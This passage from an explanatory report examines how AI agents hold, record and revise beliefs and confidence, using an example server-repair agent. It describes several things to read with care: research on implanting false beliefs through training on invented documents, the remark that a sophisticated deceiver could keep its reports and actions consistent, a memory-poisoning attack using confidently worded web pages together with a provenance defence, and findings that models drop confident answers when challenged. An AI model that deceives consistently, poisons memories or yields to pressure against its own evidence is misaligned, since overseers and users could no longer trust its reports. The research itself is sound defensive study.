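| 0.5 | Gain 0.5 or lose 1 | A missed failure costs half as much | 66.7% | Decline; leave the disk |

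If the agent makes all these choices, it is acting as if its credence lies between 50% and 66.7%, which fits the 60% it stated. If it replaces the disk even in the last row, it is acting on a higher credence. If it follows every error-cost instruction correctly but turns down all the bets, it may be averse to gambling. The engineer needs several framings to tell these cases apart. She also needs choices on both sides of 60%, because an agent at 60% and an agent at 95% would give identical answers in the first three rows.

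### Predicting decisions from one hidden number

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) used questions like these to test whether a single degree of belief can predict what a model will do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three domains. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the deduction game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher average result.

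Each case came with 16 separate prompts. One asked for a probability as a number, and two asked for a likelihood in broader categories. The other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to screen the patient. Of these, one was a plain request, and the rest were four bets, four error-cost instructions and four explicit probability thresholds, matched as in the table, with r set to 2, 4, 9 and 19.

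Smolin and Wilder assumed that for each case the model has one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, that stands for its degree of belief. The probability it states should scatter around z. The chance P that it says yes to a decision prompt should rise with z as follows:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + b · log(z / (1 − z)), with b > 0.

The values of a and b differ from prompt to prompt. Together they set the degree of belief at which the model switches from no to yes, and b sets how sharply it switches. But z must be the same for all 16 prompts about a case. If a model answered each prompt without using a common estimate, no single z would fit its answers.

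The researchers estimated a and b on one set of cases. On new cases, they worked out z from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They also worked out z from the decisions alone and used it to predict the answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time and explained about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Adding a second hidden number for each case made almost no difference.

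To check whether the method only learns each model's habits for each kind of prompt, Smolin and Wilder also predicted decisions in a framing they had left out of the fitting, in a domain they had left out, and in both at once. Predictions for the most capable models remained highly accurate. Accuracy fell much more for weaker models, which suggests that their answers depend more on the particular setting.

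For the best models, the single stated probability captured over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined, so an engineer could use this result without running 16 prompts. The stated probability was a much poorer summary for weak models.

Weak models also responded differently to equivalent framings. Many needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to follow the matching threshold instruction. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models the researchers examined closely, switched from no to yes near the instructed thresholds. Smolin and Wilder suggest that weaker models may still have degrees of belief without holding them as probabilities. Such a model could reliably tell which of two disks was more likely to fail, but its "60%" would mean little as a probability.

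The study also bears on whether beliefs belong to a model or to an instance. The researchers had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each passage. About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case came from differences between the passages. Two instances of the repair agent could therefore read the same logs, reason differently and reach different credences. Neither model was among the strongest in the study, so the share could differ for the best ones.

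### What a stated probability leaves out

An agent's stated probability can predict its decisions well and still omit something the agent knows. Suppose the repair agent says that each of 100 disks has a 60% chance of failing, then replaces 50 of them. If more of the replaced disks than the remaining ones were failing, the agent was acting on information that its 60% didn't convey.

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses two conditions to test whether an agent's answers and actions reflect one belief. First, once an observer knows the agent's stated probability, its action should give no further information about whether the claim is true. Second, a higher stated probability should shift the agent's choices towards actions that turn out better if the claim is true. Both conditions hold for a wide range of agents that act roughly rationally on their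 beliefs, so the researchers didn't have to make assumptions about a model's preferences.

DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and two settings of GPT-5 were given four medical diagnosis tasks and asked for probabilities and decisions in separate contexts. All 16 combinations of model and task failed the information test, though the failures were mostly small for the stronger models. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the true diagnosis by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek, and by 15% for Llama. Only Llama clearly violated the second condition, and only on one task.

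Recalibrating the probabilities didn't fix the information failures, because recalibration can't recover information the agent left out of them. Models that acted consistently didn't always give coherent probabilities either. A patient's overall chance of disease should equal the average of the chances with and without some symptom, weighted by how likely the symptom is. Models that did well on the decision tests often broke this rule.

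Passing both tests wouldn't prove that an agent reports its beliefs sincerely. Yamin and colleagues note that a sophisticated deceiver could keep its reports and actions consistent.

### Bets, searches and challenges

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on three tasks and found that the models often acted against their own confidence.

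In the betting task, the models first gave probabilities for 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. In a separate prompt, the researchers gave each model a market price and $100 to bet with. If a model thinks yes is 60% likely and the market price implies 50%, it should bet on yes. It should stake the full $100 to maximise its average winnings, or (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 20% of it, which is $20, to maximise the average logarithm of its wealth. Each model chose the side favoured by its own confidence at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models often chose the wrong side on most questions. Arithmetic wasn't the obstacle for most models, since all but one had consistently picked the right side in a warm-up with a fair coin.

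In another task, the models could answer trivia questions directly or, if unsure, use a search tool that reliably gave correct answers. They should have searched more often when their confidence was low. In most models, confidence and searching were only moderately related in this way, and in some they were almost unrelated.

In the third task, the user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should defend its confident answers more often than its doubtful ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect consistency and 0 is no relationship, GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only 0.44. Better-calibrated models were barely more consistent across the three tasks, though seven models are too few to support a firm conclusion. The repair agent's confidence figures could be accurate on a test set, yet the agent might still abandon its surest diagnoses when a manager objects.

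### Do the results conflict?

Differences between the models probably explain part of the gap. The two studies have no model in common, and Smolin and Wilder's strongest models are more recent. Their weaker models also behaved inconsistently. But capability can't fully explain the gap, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the strongest models of its time and handled challenges no better than some small open models.

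The betting tasks also differed. Pal and colleagues showed the market price only when they asked for the bet, and told the model to form its own estimate again before betting. A model could reasonably move its estimate towards the market price, though not past it. But its estimate might also change from 47% in one run to 43% in the next just because it reasoned differently, which would reverse its bet if the market price were 45%. Some of the confidence figures also came from the probabilities the model assigned to a one-letter answer without reasoning, while the bets allowed reasoning. Smolin and Wilder asked for reasoning before every answer and offered fixed odds with no market price.

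The studies also applied different standards. Smolin and Wilder fitted a separate switching point for each prompt, so a model that always required better odds could still count as having one belief. Pal and colleagues compared each bet with a fixed rule, but their search and challenge tasks were more lenient. Those tasks only required behaviour to change with confidence in the right direction, so noise near a market price can't explain the failures on them.

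A more important difference may be that the search and challenge tasks concerned the model's confidence in its own answers, while Smolin and Wilder asked about patients, players and experiments. A model could act consistently on its beliefs about the world but not on its doubts about itself. For example, the repair agent might replace disks as its 60% estimate implies, yet not ask for help when it gives its own repair a 30% chance of success.

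The results are compatible. For a recent, capable model making a single decision about the world, a stated probability is a good guide to what it will do. We have much less reason to assume that the model will search, ask for help or keep its answer when challenged whenever its confidence warrants it. Engineers should test those behaviours directly on the agent they plan to use.

### Beliefs implanted by training

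In most of these tests, researchers have to guess what the model believes. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, avoided this problem by trying to give models particular false beliefs and then checking how deep the beliefs went. They used 24 false claims, ranging from plausible reports of recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One of the claims was that cakes usually bake at 450°F, when the correct temperature is 350°F.

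The study compared three ways of implanting a claim in a model. The first asserted the claim persuasively in the model's instructions. The second edited the weights thought to store the original fact. The third trained the model on 40,000 ordinary web pages mixed with 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that treated the claim as true.

To test generality, they gave the model tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. In the cake example, these included writing code for a smart oven and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. To test robustness, they told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from common sense. They also had another model argue against the claim over four rounds. They used probes to see whether the model represented the claim as true.

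Instructions changed what the model did in related tasks, but it often abandoned the claim when challenged in debate. Editing the weights worked poorly throughout. Training on documents usually produced a belief that spread to related tasks and that the model kept when challenged. Longer reasoning made little difference. For example, one model recalled that 350°F was the common advice but still concluded that 450°F was best.

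Models only partly adopted the least plausible claims they were trained on. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. An engineer who tested the model only on physics problems would have concluded that it believed the law.

The probes could also mislead. Ordinary truth probes usually classified the claims from the instructions as true, even though the model abandoned many of them under pressure. The researchers trained stricter probes, on a smaller model, to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. These detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones implanted by document training, including every claim about events after the model's original training data ended.

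Even when a probe separates an implanted claim from real knowledge, the model may still believe the claim. Slocum and colleagues found that their invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did, and the probe may have detected traces of that style.

A company that trained its repair agent on outdated manuals could accidentally implant a false belief about which port a server uses. The agent might then use the wrong port in every script, defend that choice when an engineer objected, and represent the belief internally just as it represents true facts. All its answers and actions would reflect one belief, but the engineer would still have to check the server to find out that the belief was false.

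## Keeping a record of beliefs and revising it

An engineer can correct an agent's false belief about a port much more easily when it is an entry in a belief store than when it exists only in the agent's weights. How much the store helps depends on what the agent records with each claim and how it handles old entries when new information arrives.

### What an entry holds

The simplest entry is a bare sentence, such as "the customer database runs version 3". Anyone who later doubts it will want to know how sure the agent was and why. A fuller entry for the repair agent might look like this:

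| Field | Example | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Customer database, version: 3 | Finding every entry about the same thing |
| Probability | 0.82 | Deciding whether to check before acting |
| Source | Configuration file on the server | Judging how far to trust the claim |
| Date | 4 June | Noticing that the claim may be out of date |
| Reasons | Entry 112: this file belongs to the live server | Finding what falls if entry 112 is wrong |
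| Status | Active | Keeping replaced entries out of current answers |

An entry's source is the file, person or tool that supplied it. Its reasons are other claims that it can't survive without. Most agent memories record neither probabilities nor reasons. StateMem, a store that Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, built and tested, does record reasons. Each entry has an identifier, a piece of free text, a priority, the speaker and turn it came from, and links to the entries it was derived from. (Some agents keep their instructions and values in the same files, where new evidence alone shouldn't be enough to change an entry.)

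StateMem writes to its record after every turn of a conversation, while other systems write after a whole session. In either case, it helps to record the reasons at the same time as the belief. When an agent concludes that a backup works, for example, its context contains the test result and the server's name, but it won't a month later.

When an entry changes, an agent should keep the old version so that it can answer questions about the past. An engineer who asks which version was running during the March crash, for example, needs the entry that was true in March. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, compared six ways of updating an agent's memory. The agent answered 42% of questions about the past correctly when a model rewrote old memories in place, and between 95% and 100% with the five methods that kept the old text.

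The alternative is to mark the old entry as superseded and withhold it from current answers. Fan and colleagues tested this on 234 invented projects, purchases and household budgets in which facts changed over many sessions. The model DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 17% of questions correctly when entries were stored without marking, 30% when superseded entries were marked, and 36% with the full system. With the whole conversation in its context instead, it answered 15% correctly, so having the facts in context was not enough.

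### Truth maintenance

Programs stored reasons alongside beliefs long before language models existed. In Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system (1979), each belief has one or more justifications, which list the other beliefs it depends on. A belief is "in" while at least one of its justifications holds, and "out" when none does.

Suppose the repair agent believes that it can safely restart the database because last night's backup succeeded, but then finds that the backup file is corrupt. A truth maintenance system labels "the backup succeeded" out, follows the links, and labels "a restart is safe" out as well. If the agent had a second justification, such as a live copy of the database on another machine, "a restart is safe" would stay in. A justification can also rest on the absence of a belief, which allows defaults. For example, the agent can assume that a server runs Linux unless it has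 a reason to think otherwise.

Doyle's system holds one set of beliefs at a time, so comparing two diagnoses means switching between them and relabelling everything. Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version (1986) labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions it follows from. For example, "a new disk will restore the login service" might be labelled {the disk is faulty}, and "the service will crash again tonight" might be labelled {the memory is faulty}. This lets the program work with both diagnoses at once. When a test rules out a set of assumptions, the program deletes that set from every label. The drawback is the number of possible sets, since 20 assumptions can combine in more than a million ways.

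In both systems, other software supplied the justifications in a fixed format. An agent built on a language model has to extract them from logs and chat messages, and modern versions fail at this step.

### The AGM theory

Following links doesn't settle which belief to give up when several beliefs together contradict a new fact. Suppose the repair agent believes that the backups work and that the backup tool works only with version 2 of the database, and then learns that the database runs version 3. It has to give up one of the two beliefs, and logic doesn't determine which.

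Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the standard theory of such changes in 1985, and it bears their initials. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, survey it along with its critics. Let K be everything the agent believes, including every logical consequence of its beliefs. The theory has three operations:

- Expansion, K + α, adds the claim α and all that follows from it, even if the result is contradictory.
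- Contraction, K − α, gives up α and enough other beliefs that α no longer follows from the rest.
- Revision, K * α, adds α and keeps the whole consistent.

The Levi identity builds revision out of the other two:

K * α = (K − ¬α) + α.

To accept that the database runs version 3, the agent first gives up whatever implies that it doesn't, and then adds the new claim.

Revision must satisfy a set of postulates. The new claim must be among the resulting beliefs (success), and those beliefs must be consistent if the new claim is. Revision may add nothing beyond what expansion would add, and if the new claim contradicts none of the agent's beliefs, the agent must keep them all. Logically equivalent claims must have the same effect. Together these postulates express the idea of minimal change. To choose between the two beliefs about backups, the agent also needs to rank how firmly it holds each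 one, and the theory offers little guidance on how to get that ranking.

Critics have objected to nearly every part of this. A set that contains all its own consequences is infinite, and exact revision is intractable in the worst case, so later researchers turned to finite "belief bases" that list only the explicit beliefs. A logically closed set also doesn't record whether the agent read a belief in a file or deduced it. The success postulate requires the agent to accept whatever it hears last, even from an anonymous forum post. And although an agent revises its beliefs continually, the postulates say almost nothing about how one revision should affect the next.

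The most disputed postulate is recovery. It requires that an agent which gives up α and then accepts it again should get all its old beliefs back:

K ⊆ (K − α) + α.

Suppose the repair agent reads that the database has a copy in Frankfurt, and so also believes that a copy exists. It then learns that the document describes another company, and gives up both beliefs. Later a colleague mentions that there is a copy somewhere. Recovery now requires the agent to believe again that there is a copy in Frankfurt, which would be absurd, because its only reason for believing that was the wrong document. An agent that kept the reasons for its beliefs would not restore this one.

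AGM also treats belief as all or nothing, while most of what the repair agent reads only makes a claim more or less likely.

### One probability for each possible value

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes a memory store called Nous. For each attribute of each thing, Nous lists the possible values with probabilities that add up to 1. For a server's version, it might list v2 at 0.70, v3 at 0.20 and "unknown" at 0.10.

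When a report arrives, Nous applies Bayes' rule. Let ε be the chance that the report is wrong and n the number of listed values. The likelihood L(v) of the report is 1 − ε if v is the value reported, and ε/(n − 1) if it isn't. The new probability of each value is

p<sub>new</sub>(v) = L(v) · p(v) / Σ<sub>u</sub> L(u) · p(u).

Say a report gives the version as v3, and reports of this kind are wrong 10% of the time. Then v3 gets 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18, v2 gets 0.05 × 0.70 = 0.035, and "unknown" gets 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005. These add up to 0.22, so the new probability of v3 is 0.18/0.22, or about 0.82. The same report from a source that is wrong 40% of the time has a much smaller effect:

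| Value | Before | After a report of v3 with error rate 0.1 | After a report of v3 with error rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| v2 | 0.70 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| v3 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Unknown | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The weak report shifts the belief without deciding it, which AGM's success postulate would not allow. A second report of the same quality would bring the probability of v3 to 0.69. The formula assumes that each report is separate evidence. If both reports copy the same old wiki page, the second should not change the belief. The agent can only know this if it recorded each report's source.

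Nous also measures how surprising each report is, as −log<sub>2</sub> p, where p is the probability of the reported value before the update. A report of v3 has 2.3 bits of surprise here, and a report of v2 has only 0.5. For every update, the store keeps the probabilities before and after, the surprise, the time and the text that caused the change. An engineer can therefore search for large changes and read the text that caused them. However, what an agent says over a long conversation can shift without any entry in the store changing.

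Without new reports, beliefs fade. After a time t, each probability becomes

p<sub>t</sub>(v) = λ<sup>t</sup> p<sub>0</sub>(v) + (1 − λ<sup>t</sup>)/n,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the pace. By the time λ<sup>t</sup> has fallen to one half, the 0.82 for v3 has dropped to 0.58. Each attribute can have its own λ, which makes sense because free disk space changes by the hour and port numbers hardly ever do. It makes less sense that every value drifts towards an equal share, however implausible it was to begin with. Singh reports no evidence for or against this fading, because the benchmark never triggered it.

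### Separate hypotheses

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes BeliefMem to address the way an early mistake can keep an agent from finding the evidence that would correct it. Suppose an agent calls an outside service, gets several timeouts and records that the service has failed, when it was only limiting the number of requests for an hour. The agent then avoids the service, so it never sees that the service works.

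BeliefMem stores each possible explanation as a separate entry with its own probability and shows the agent all of them. When an observation supports an explanation, its probability rises from p to

1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ),

where Δ is the strength of the evidence. This rule is called noisy-OR. With Δ = 0.4, a timeout would raise "the service has failed" from 0.50 to 0.70, and "the service is limiting requests" from 0.60 to 0.76. No entry can go above 0.99, and when new evidence favours a rival explanation, the method cuts the entry to 0.25.

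These two figures add up to 1.46, so they can't both be the chances of competing explanations. Liao and colleagues deliberately scored each explanation separately so that the agent can add one it hadn't thought of without rescaling the rest, whereas Nous has to adjust its existing values to add a new one. But the scores measure accumulated support, so an engineer who treated 0.76 as a 76% chance when deciding which repairs to review would be making a mistake.

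### When probabilities help

The probabilities in Nous made little difference on ordinary questions about past conversations. Singh switched off the Bayesian update on 385 questions from LoCoMo, a common test of conversational memory, and kept only the newest value of each fact. The score rose from 69.6 to 72.5 under one scoring method and fell from 36.8 to 36.3 under a stricter one. Most facts in such conversations come up once or change once, so the newest value is usually right. Nous also had no information about which statements to trust, so it gave them all the same reliability.

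Singh supplied that information by having a model rate each statement by its wording. Confident statements averaged 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. The next test used 60 invented scenarios in which an attribute changed over time and some of the statements about it were false. Nous got every answer right on the realistic scenarios, while keeping the newest value scored 67 and a capable model that read all the statements in order scored 90. Nous had the largest advantage where false statements were mixed with true ones.

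This result shows that the mechanism works when it gets the right input. It doesn't show how often real conversations provide such input, because the test was designed to make confident statements more likely to be true in four of the five scenario types. In the fifth, the true statement was hedged and the false one was confident. Nous scored 0 there, and keeping the newest value scored 42.

Probabilities may be more useful when the agent has to find something out. In *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested agents in two text simulations, one of household chores and one of school science experiments. Some agents could consult a memory of what they had already seen. If they asked about an object they hadn't come across, they learned only that it hadn't been seen yet. Other agents could consult a belief, which listed the places where the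 object might still be and the probability of each. If a mug could be in any of five cabinets, each started at 20%, and after the agent found one empty, the other four rose to 25%.

In both simulations, agents built on two small open models did consistently better with a record of beliefs than with memory. Kumar and colleagues then made some hiding places more likely than others and compared agents that saw the probabilities with agents that saw only the list of places. The two groups had similar final scores, but the agents that saw the probabilities took fewer steps.

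The comparison is somewhat biased towards belief, because the researchers wrote the beliefs by hand and included the game's own rules about where objects can appear. In one task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to heat an egg that was in the rubbish bin. Without the belief, it searched shelves and drawers where the game never puts eggs until it ran out of moves, whereas with the belief it tried the sensible places first and then looked in the bin. Nobody could give the repair agent such a complete list of possible server faults. In both simulations, Sonnet came close to the top score even without the belief, so the belief mostly saved it a few steps.

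### Facts that go out of date without a contradiction

In all these examples, the new report concerns the same attribute as the old entry, but often it concerns a different one. Suppose a user tells an assistant that he cycles to work every day, and months later mentions that he has broken his leg. The two statements don't contradict each other, yet a good assistant would stop planning bicycle trips.

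In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) built 400 scenarios of this kind and placed them in conversation histories of up to 150,000 tokens. Half changed the attribute itself, such as by having the user sign a lease in another city, and half changed something else that undermined the old fact, like the broken leg. For each scenario, the researchers asked whether the old fact still held, asked a question that assumed it did, and made an ordinary request that depended on the new situation.

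The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2% of the 1,200 questions correctly. When the attribute itself had changed, it noticed the change 92% of the time if asked directly. When the question assumed the old fact was still true, it objected 30% of the time, and 14% of the time if the change was indirect. Stronger models have come out since and may do better. But an engineer who tests her agent by asking "is this still true?" will overestimate how often it catches outdated facts in use, because her colleagues will usually assume the facts still hold.

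Most of the memory systems that Chao and colleagues tried didn't help. The best of them, LightMem, usually had the new information in memory and retrieved it for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but it still answered 99% of those wrongly. The problem began when the new information came in, because LightMem marked only 3.3% of the conflicting old entries it recalled as needing an update.

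When new information arrives in the researchers' own prototype, CUPMEM, a model looks for entries that it might affect, including entries about other attributes, and decides whether to keep, retire or replace each one or mark it as unknown. With the small model GPT-4o mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. On ordinary requests, though, it scored only 32% and 43% in the two halves of the test, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71% and 55% with no store.

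### Conclusions that outlive their reasons

Sometimes no model could detect a problem from the information in its context. For example, an agent checks a software library and records that it passed. The library depends on a component digitally signed with a certain key. Twenty-two sessions later, someone mentions that the key has been revoked. When the agent is asked to publish the library, it retrieves the old result, which was true when written, but nothing about the key.

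In *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) simulated 60 such worlds, with 2,903 decisions about whether to publish an item. An agent with an ordinary memory of facts published 62% of the items that had become unsafe because something they depended on had failed. The rate was 55% when the failure was one step away and 71% when it was three or more steps away. When the memory's writer and reader could see the entire store, the agent still published 25% of the unsafe items.

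Their remedy, Tether, adds a field to each recorded result listing the exact versions of the things it depends on. Before the agent reads its memory, a program follows these links through the whole store. If anything a result depends on has failed or has a newer version, the program shows the result as unsettled, and the agent checks again. This is Doyle's method applied to notes in plain language. The share of such items that the agent published fell to 0.3%, with 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding every old result after any failure was just as safe but needed 32% more checks than Tether. When the researchers instead showed the agent the related entries and left it to work out what followed, the share was 2.6%.

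Tether depends on complete links. In the main test, the message requesting a check also listed the dependencies, and the model recorded nearly all of them. The agent published 9.4% of the unsafe items when the dependencies came up in an earlier session and 22.1% when they came up in a later one. It published 1 of 370 items when every link was in place and 40 of 81 when one was missing. A weaker model that missed both links and failures published 30% of the unsafe items even in the main test. The researchers conclude that an agent with incomplete links should still check everything if even one bad release is unacceptable.

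PACMI uses more detailed labels. When new evidence replaces an entry, PACMI marks that entry as superseded, the claims it supported as needing verification, and past decisions that used those claims as history only. Everything else stays active. In 100 cases with three questions each, PACMI answered 99% of the questions correctly, compared with 90% for the best alternative. Most of its advantage came from checking whether a question assumed something outdated, and without that step it scored 83%. Turning off the spread of labels from one entry to the next raised errors only from 3 to 11 out of 300, which could be chance (p = 0.057). Each case had just six memories, and the model usually saw four of them along with the new evidence, so it could often work out the consequences on its own. The researchers also supplied the links between entries by hand.

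In StateMem, following the links slightly lowered the stronger model's score, from 37.3% to 36.3%. In long conversations, it led the system to treat conclusions that were still right as doubtful. The links seem worth using when the failure is far from the conclusion and the store is too large to show the agent at once. Those conditions fit a repair agent with a year of notes better than they fit PACMI's six memories.

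### When the conclusion should survive

Doyle's system keeps a conclusion that has lost one justification but still has another. Language models have difficulty doing this, as Park, Lim and Choi showed in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026). They told ten open models to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. Every model chose correctly before the researchers withdrew the priority.

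The models switched correctly 93.1% of the time when another candidate had the highest score, but correctly kept the original candidate only 46.7% of the time when it also had the highest score. Some models seem to have treated "withdraw B's priority" as "rule out B". The same pattern appeared in two sets of harder logic problems, but not in a set about tracking people and objects.

Short written reasoning raised the figure from 46.7% to 74.5%. Instructions to review the remaining evidence added only about 3 points on average across the four kinds of problem. Training five of the models on such cases added 32 to 53 points where the answer should stay the same. Little of this gain carried over to new kinds of problem, where training on the candidate task added 2 to 6 points. All ten models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so leading models may do better.

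This is a reason not to send the repair agent a bare message such as "the March test result no longer counts". If a program lists the reasons that remain, the agent doesn't have to search a long context for them. Tether avoids part of the problem by marking a result as unsettled rather than false, which prompts the agent to check again instead of reversing its belief.

### Why trust should follow the source

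Outsiders can plant false entries in an agent's memory, for example through web pages it reads. A memory store that bases reliability ratings on wording makes this easy, because anyone can write confidently. When Singh phrased false claims as confirmed and verified facts, the rating model gave them an average reliability of 0.96.

A writer has much less control over the channel that a claim arrives through. Singh therefore gives each channel a ceiling, high for the company's own configuration files and low for the open web, and sets the reliability of a claim to

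r = min(provenance, content),

where "provenance" is the ceiling and "content" is the rating of the wording. Hedged wording can lower trust, but confident wording can't lift it above the ceiling. In a simulation, four trusted reports established a fact and up to 50 false ones then arrived through a channel with a ceiling of 0.2. The false claim never won. It always won when the store kept the newest value or went by wording, and it won a majority vote once there were ten false reports.

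Under the update rule, when an attribute has two possible values, a report with a reliability of 0.5 is equally likely whichever value is true, so no number of such reports changes the belief. Singh found that the defence held at reliabilities up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55. By the same formula, reports about an attribute with three possible values have no effect at a reliability of one third, so a ceiling that is safe for a two-valued attribute may be too high for a three-valued one.

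The defence works only while the record of a claim's origin is kept. If a trusted tool summarises an untrusted web page and the summary inherits the tool's high ceiling, a false claim from the page prevails every time. To prevent this, the agent has to carry the original source's label through every tool and summary. Doing so restored the protection in simulation, but Singh assigned the labels by hand and did not build a system to track them. Provenance also does not protect against honest mistakes in trusted files.

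Even when low ceilings work, they also hold back true corrections. When a reliable source had to report through a channel with a ceiling of 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% where there were many conflicting statements. For example, a supplier might first announce on its public web page that version 3 of the database loses data. The repair agent should test the database before the next repair that relies on it, but it shouldn't rewrite its entry based on that page.

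## Obtaining a confidence from the agent

A belief store needs a probability for each entry, and the company needs one for each repair. Suppose the repair agent restarts a database, and the engineer immediately asks it, "How confident are you?" The agent answers 80%. She can't score that answer until she knows what the 80% is a probability of.

### The event and the moment

An agent that reports 80% confidence after repairing a login service might mean that the restart worked, that its diagnosis is right, or that the service will still be up in a week. Suppose it reports 80% after each of 100 repairs, and the restart worked in 95 of them, the diagnosis was right in 80, and the service stayed up for the week in 60. Depending on which claim it meant, the agent was 15 points underconfident, perfectly calibrated, or 20 points overconfident. If its meaning changes from day to day, a score computed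 from the record can't be interpreted, and adding more repairs won't help.

High confidence in each step also doesn't imply high confidence in the whole task. If a repair requires ten steps to all be right, and each independently has a 95% chance of being right, the repair succeeds only about 60% of the time. So the engineer should name the event and the test that will determine whether it happened, as in "What is the probability that the login service passes every hourly check for the next seven days?"

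Whoever asks for the confidence also has to specify when the agent should give it, because the agent has different information before and after its attempt, as Finlay, Kurien and colleagues explain in *CALIBER* (2026). Let x be the task, z the agent's reasoning and y its answer, with c = 1 if the answer is right. Before the attempt, the confidence should be P(c = 1 | x), which averages over every attempt the agent might make. Afterwards, it should be P(c = 1 | x, z, y), which applies only to the attempt the agent made. If the agent would fix a certain fault in six attempts out of ten, its confidence before each attempt should be 60%. Afterwards, its confidence should be higher for the six successful repairs and lower for the four failed ones. A confidence given partway through depends on the work done so far and also needs a separate record.

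Finlay and colleagues trained two models to state both figures. They rewarded the first figure for matching the share of attempts that succeeded, and the second for matching the result of the single attempt. Then they swapped the two targets to test whether the match mattered. On three sets of questions unlike the maths problems used in training, the swap made the final figure less well calibrated in both models. On difficult science questions, the larger model's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 2.5 points with matched targets and 14.3 with swapped ones. On familiar maths, the smaller model did slightly better with the swap, so the evidence for matching comes mainly from unfamiliar tasks. On those tasks, reasoning raised the smaller model's figure by only 5 points on average when its answer was right, and lowered it by only 3.6 when its answer was wrong.

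### Four methods

Much of the research on this subject goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which examined whether a model can estimate two probabilities. P(True) is the probability that an answer the model has given is right. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will get a question right, estimated before it answers.

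Suppose the repair agent has read the logs and blamed last night's crash on a faulty disk. The engineer wants the probability that this diagnosis is right, and she can get one in four ways. The figures here are invented:

| Method | What the engineer does | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a number | Requests a probability after the diagnosis | 90% |
| Sampling repeated answers | Runs the diagnosis ten times from the same logs; six runs blame the disk | 60% |
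| Reading the probability of "true" | Asks whether the diagnosis is true or false; "True" gets 0.56 and "False" 0.14 | 0.56/0.70 = 80% |
| Training a probe | Applies a classifier, trained on past diagnoses, to the model's internal activity | 45% |

All four methods could be calibrated over a long record despite this disagreement, because they use different information, just as two good weather forecasters can differ about tomorrow. But the engineer can't score one method and then rely on the figures from another.

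Asking an agent to state its confidence as a number adds only a few words of output and works with any model. The main weakness is that models use very little of the scale. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found mostly figures between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, and suggested that models were imitating the way people talk about confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values still made up between 78% and 92% of its answers. A scale from 0 to 20 worked better. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per maths question from three small reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the stated figures were below 50%, and even wrong answers mostly came with high confidence.

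No answer format was best on every measure and subject. Wang and colleagues trained one of the models with rewards for calibration and compared formats. On maths, the model gave the right answer higher confidence than the wrong one in 82% of pairs when it stated a probability, and in 74% when it chose between "low", "medium" and "high". On other subjects, the gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller with the three words (24 points) than with a stated probability (33 points).

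*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that a model reports higher confidence in its own answer than in the same answer coming from the user, so the engineer could try presenting the agent's diagnosis as a colleague's. The agent's stated confidence may also be a better guide to what it will do than to whether it is right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), stated confidence was better at predicting whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain than whether the answer was correct. That fits Smolin and Wilder's finding that a single stated probability captures most of what drives a capable model's decisions.

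Sampling repeated answers requires a full run per sample. Ten diagnoses may be feasible, but ten repairs would need ten copies of the server. Someone also has to decide which answers mean the same thing, and the result depends on the temperature setting, as Keeling and Street warned. A more serious problem is that an agent can give the same wrong answer every time, for example because it keeps misreading the same log line. Correct answers can also differ when a question has many of them. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example of asking for a composite number between 1 and 100. A model that picks numbers in that range at random will be right about three quarters of the time, though its answers will hardly ever match.

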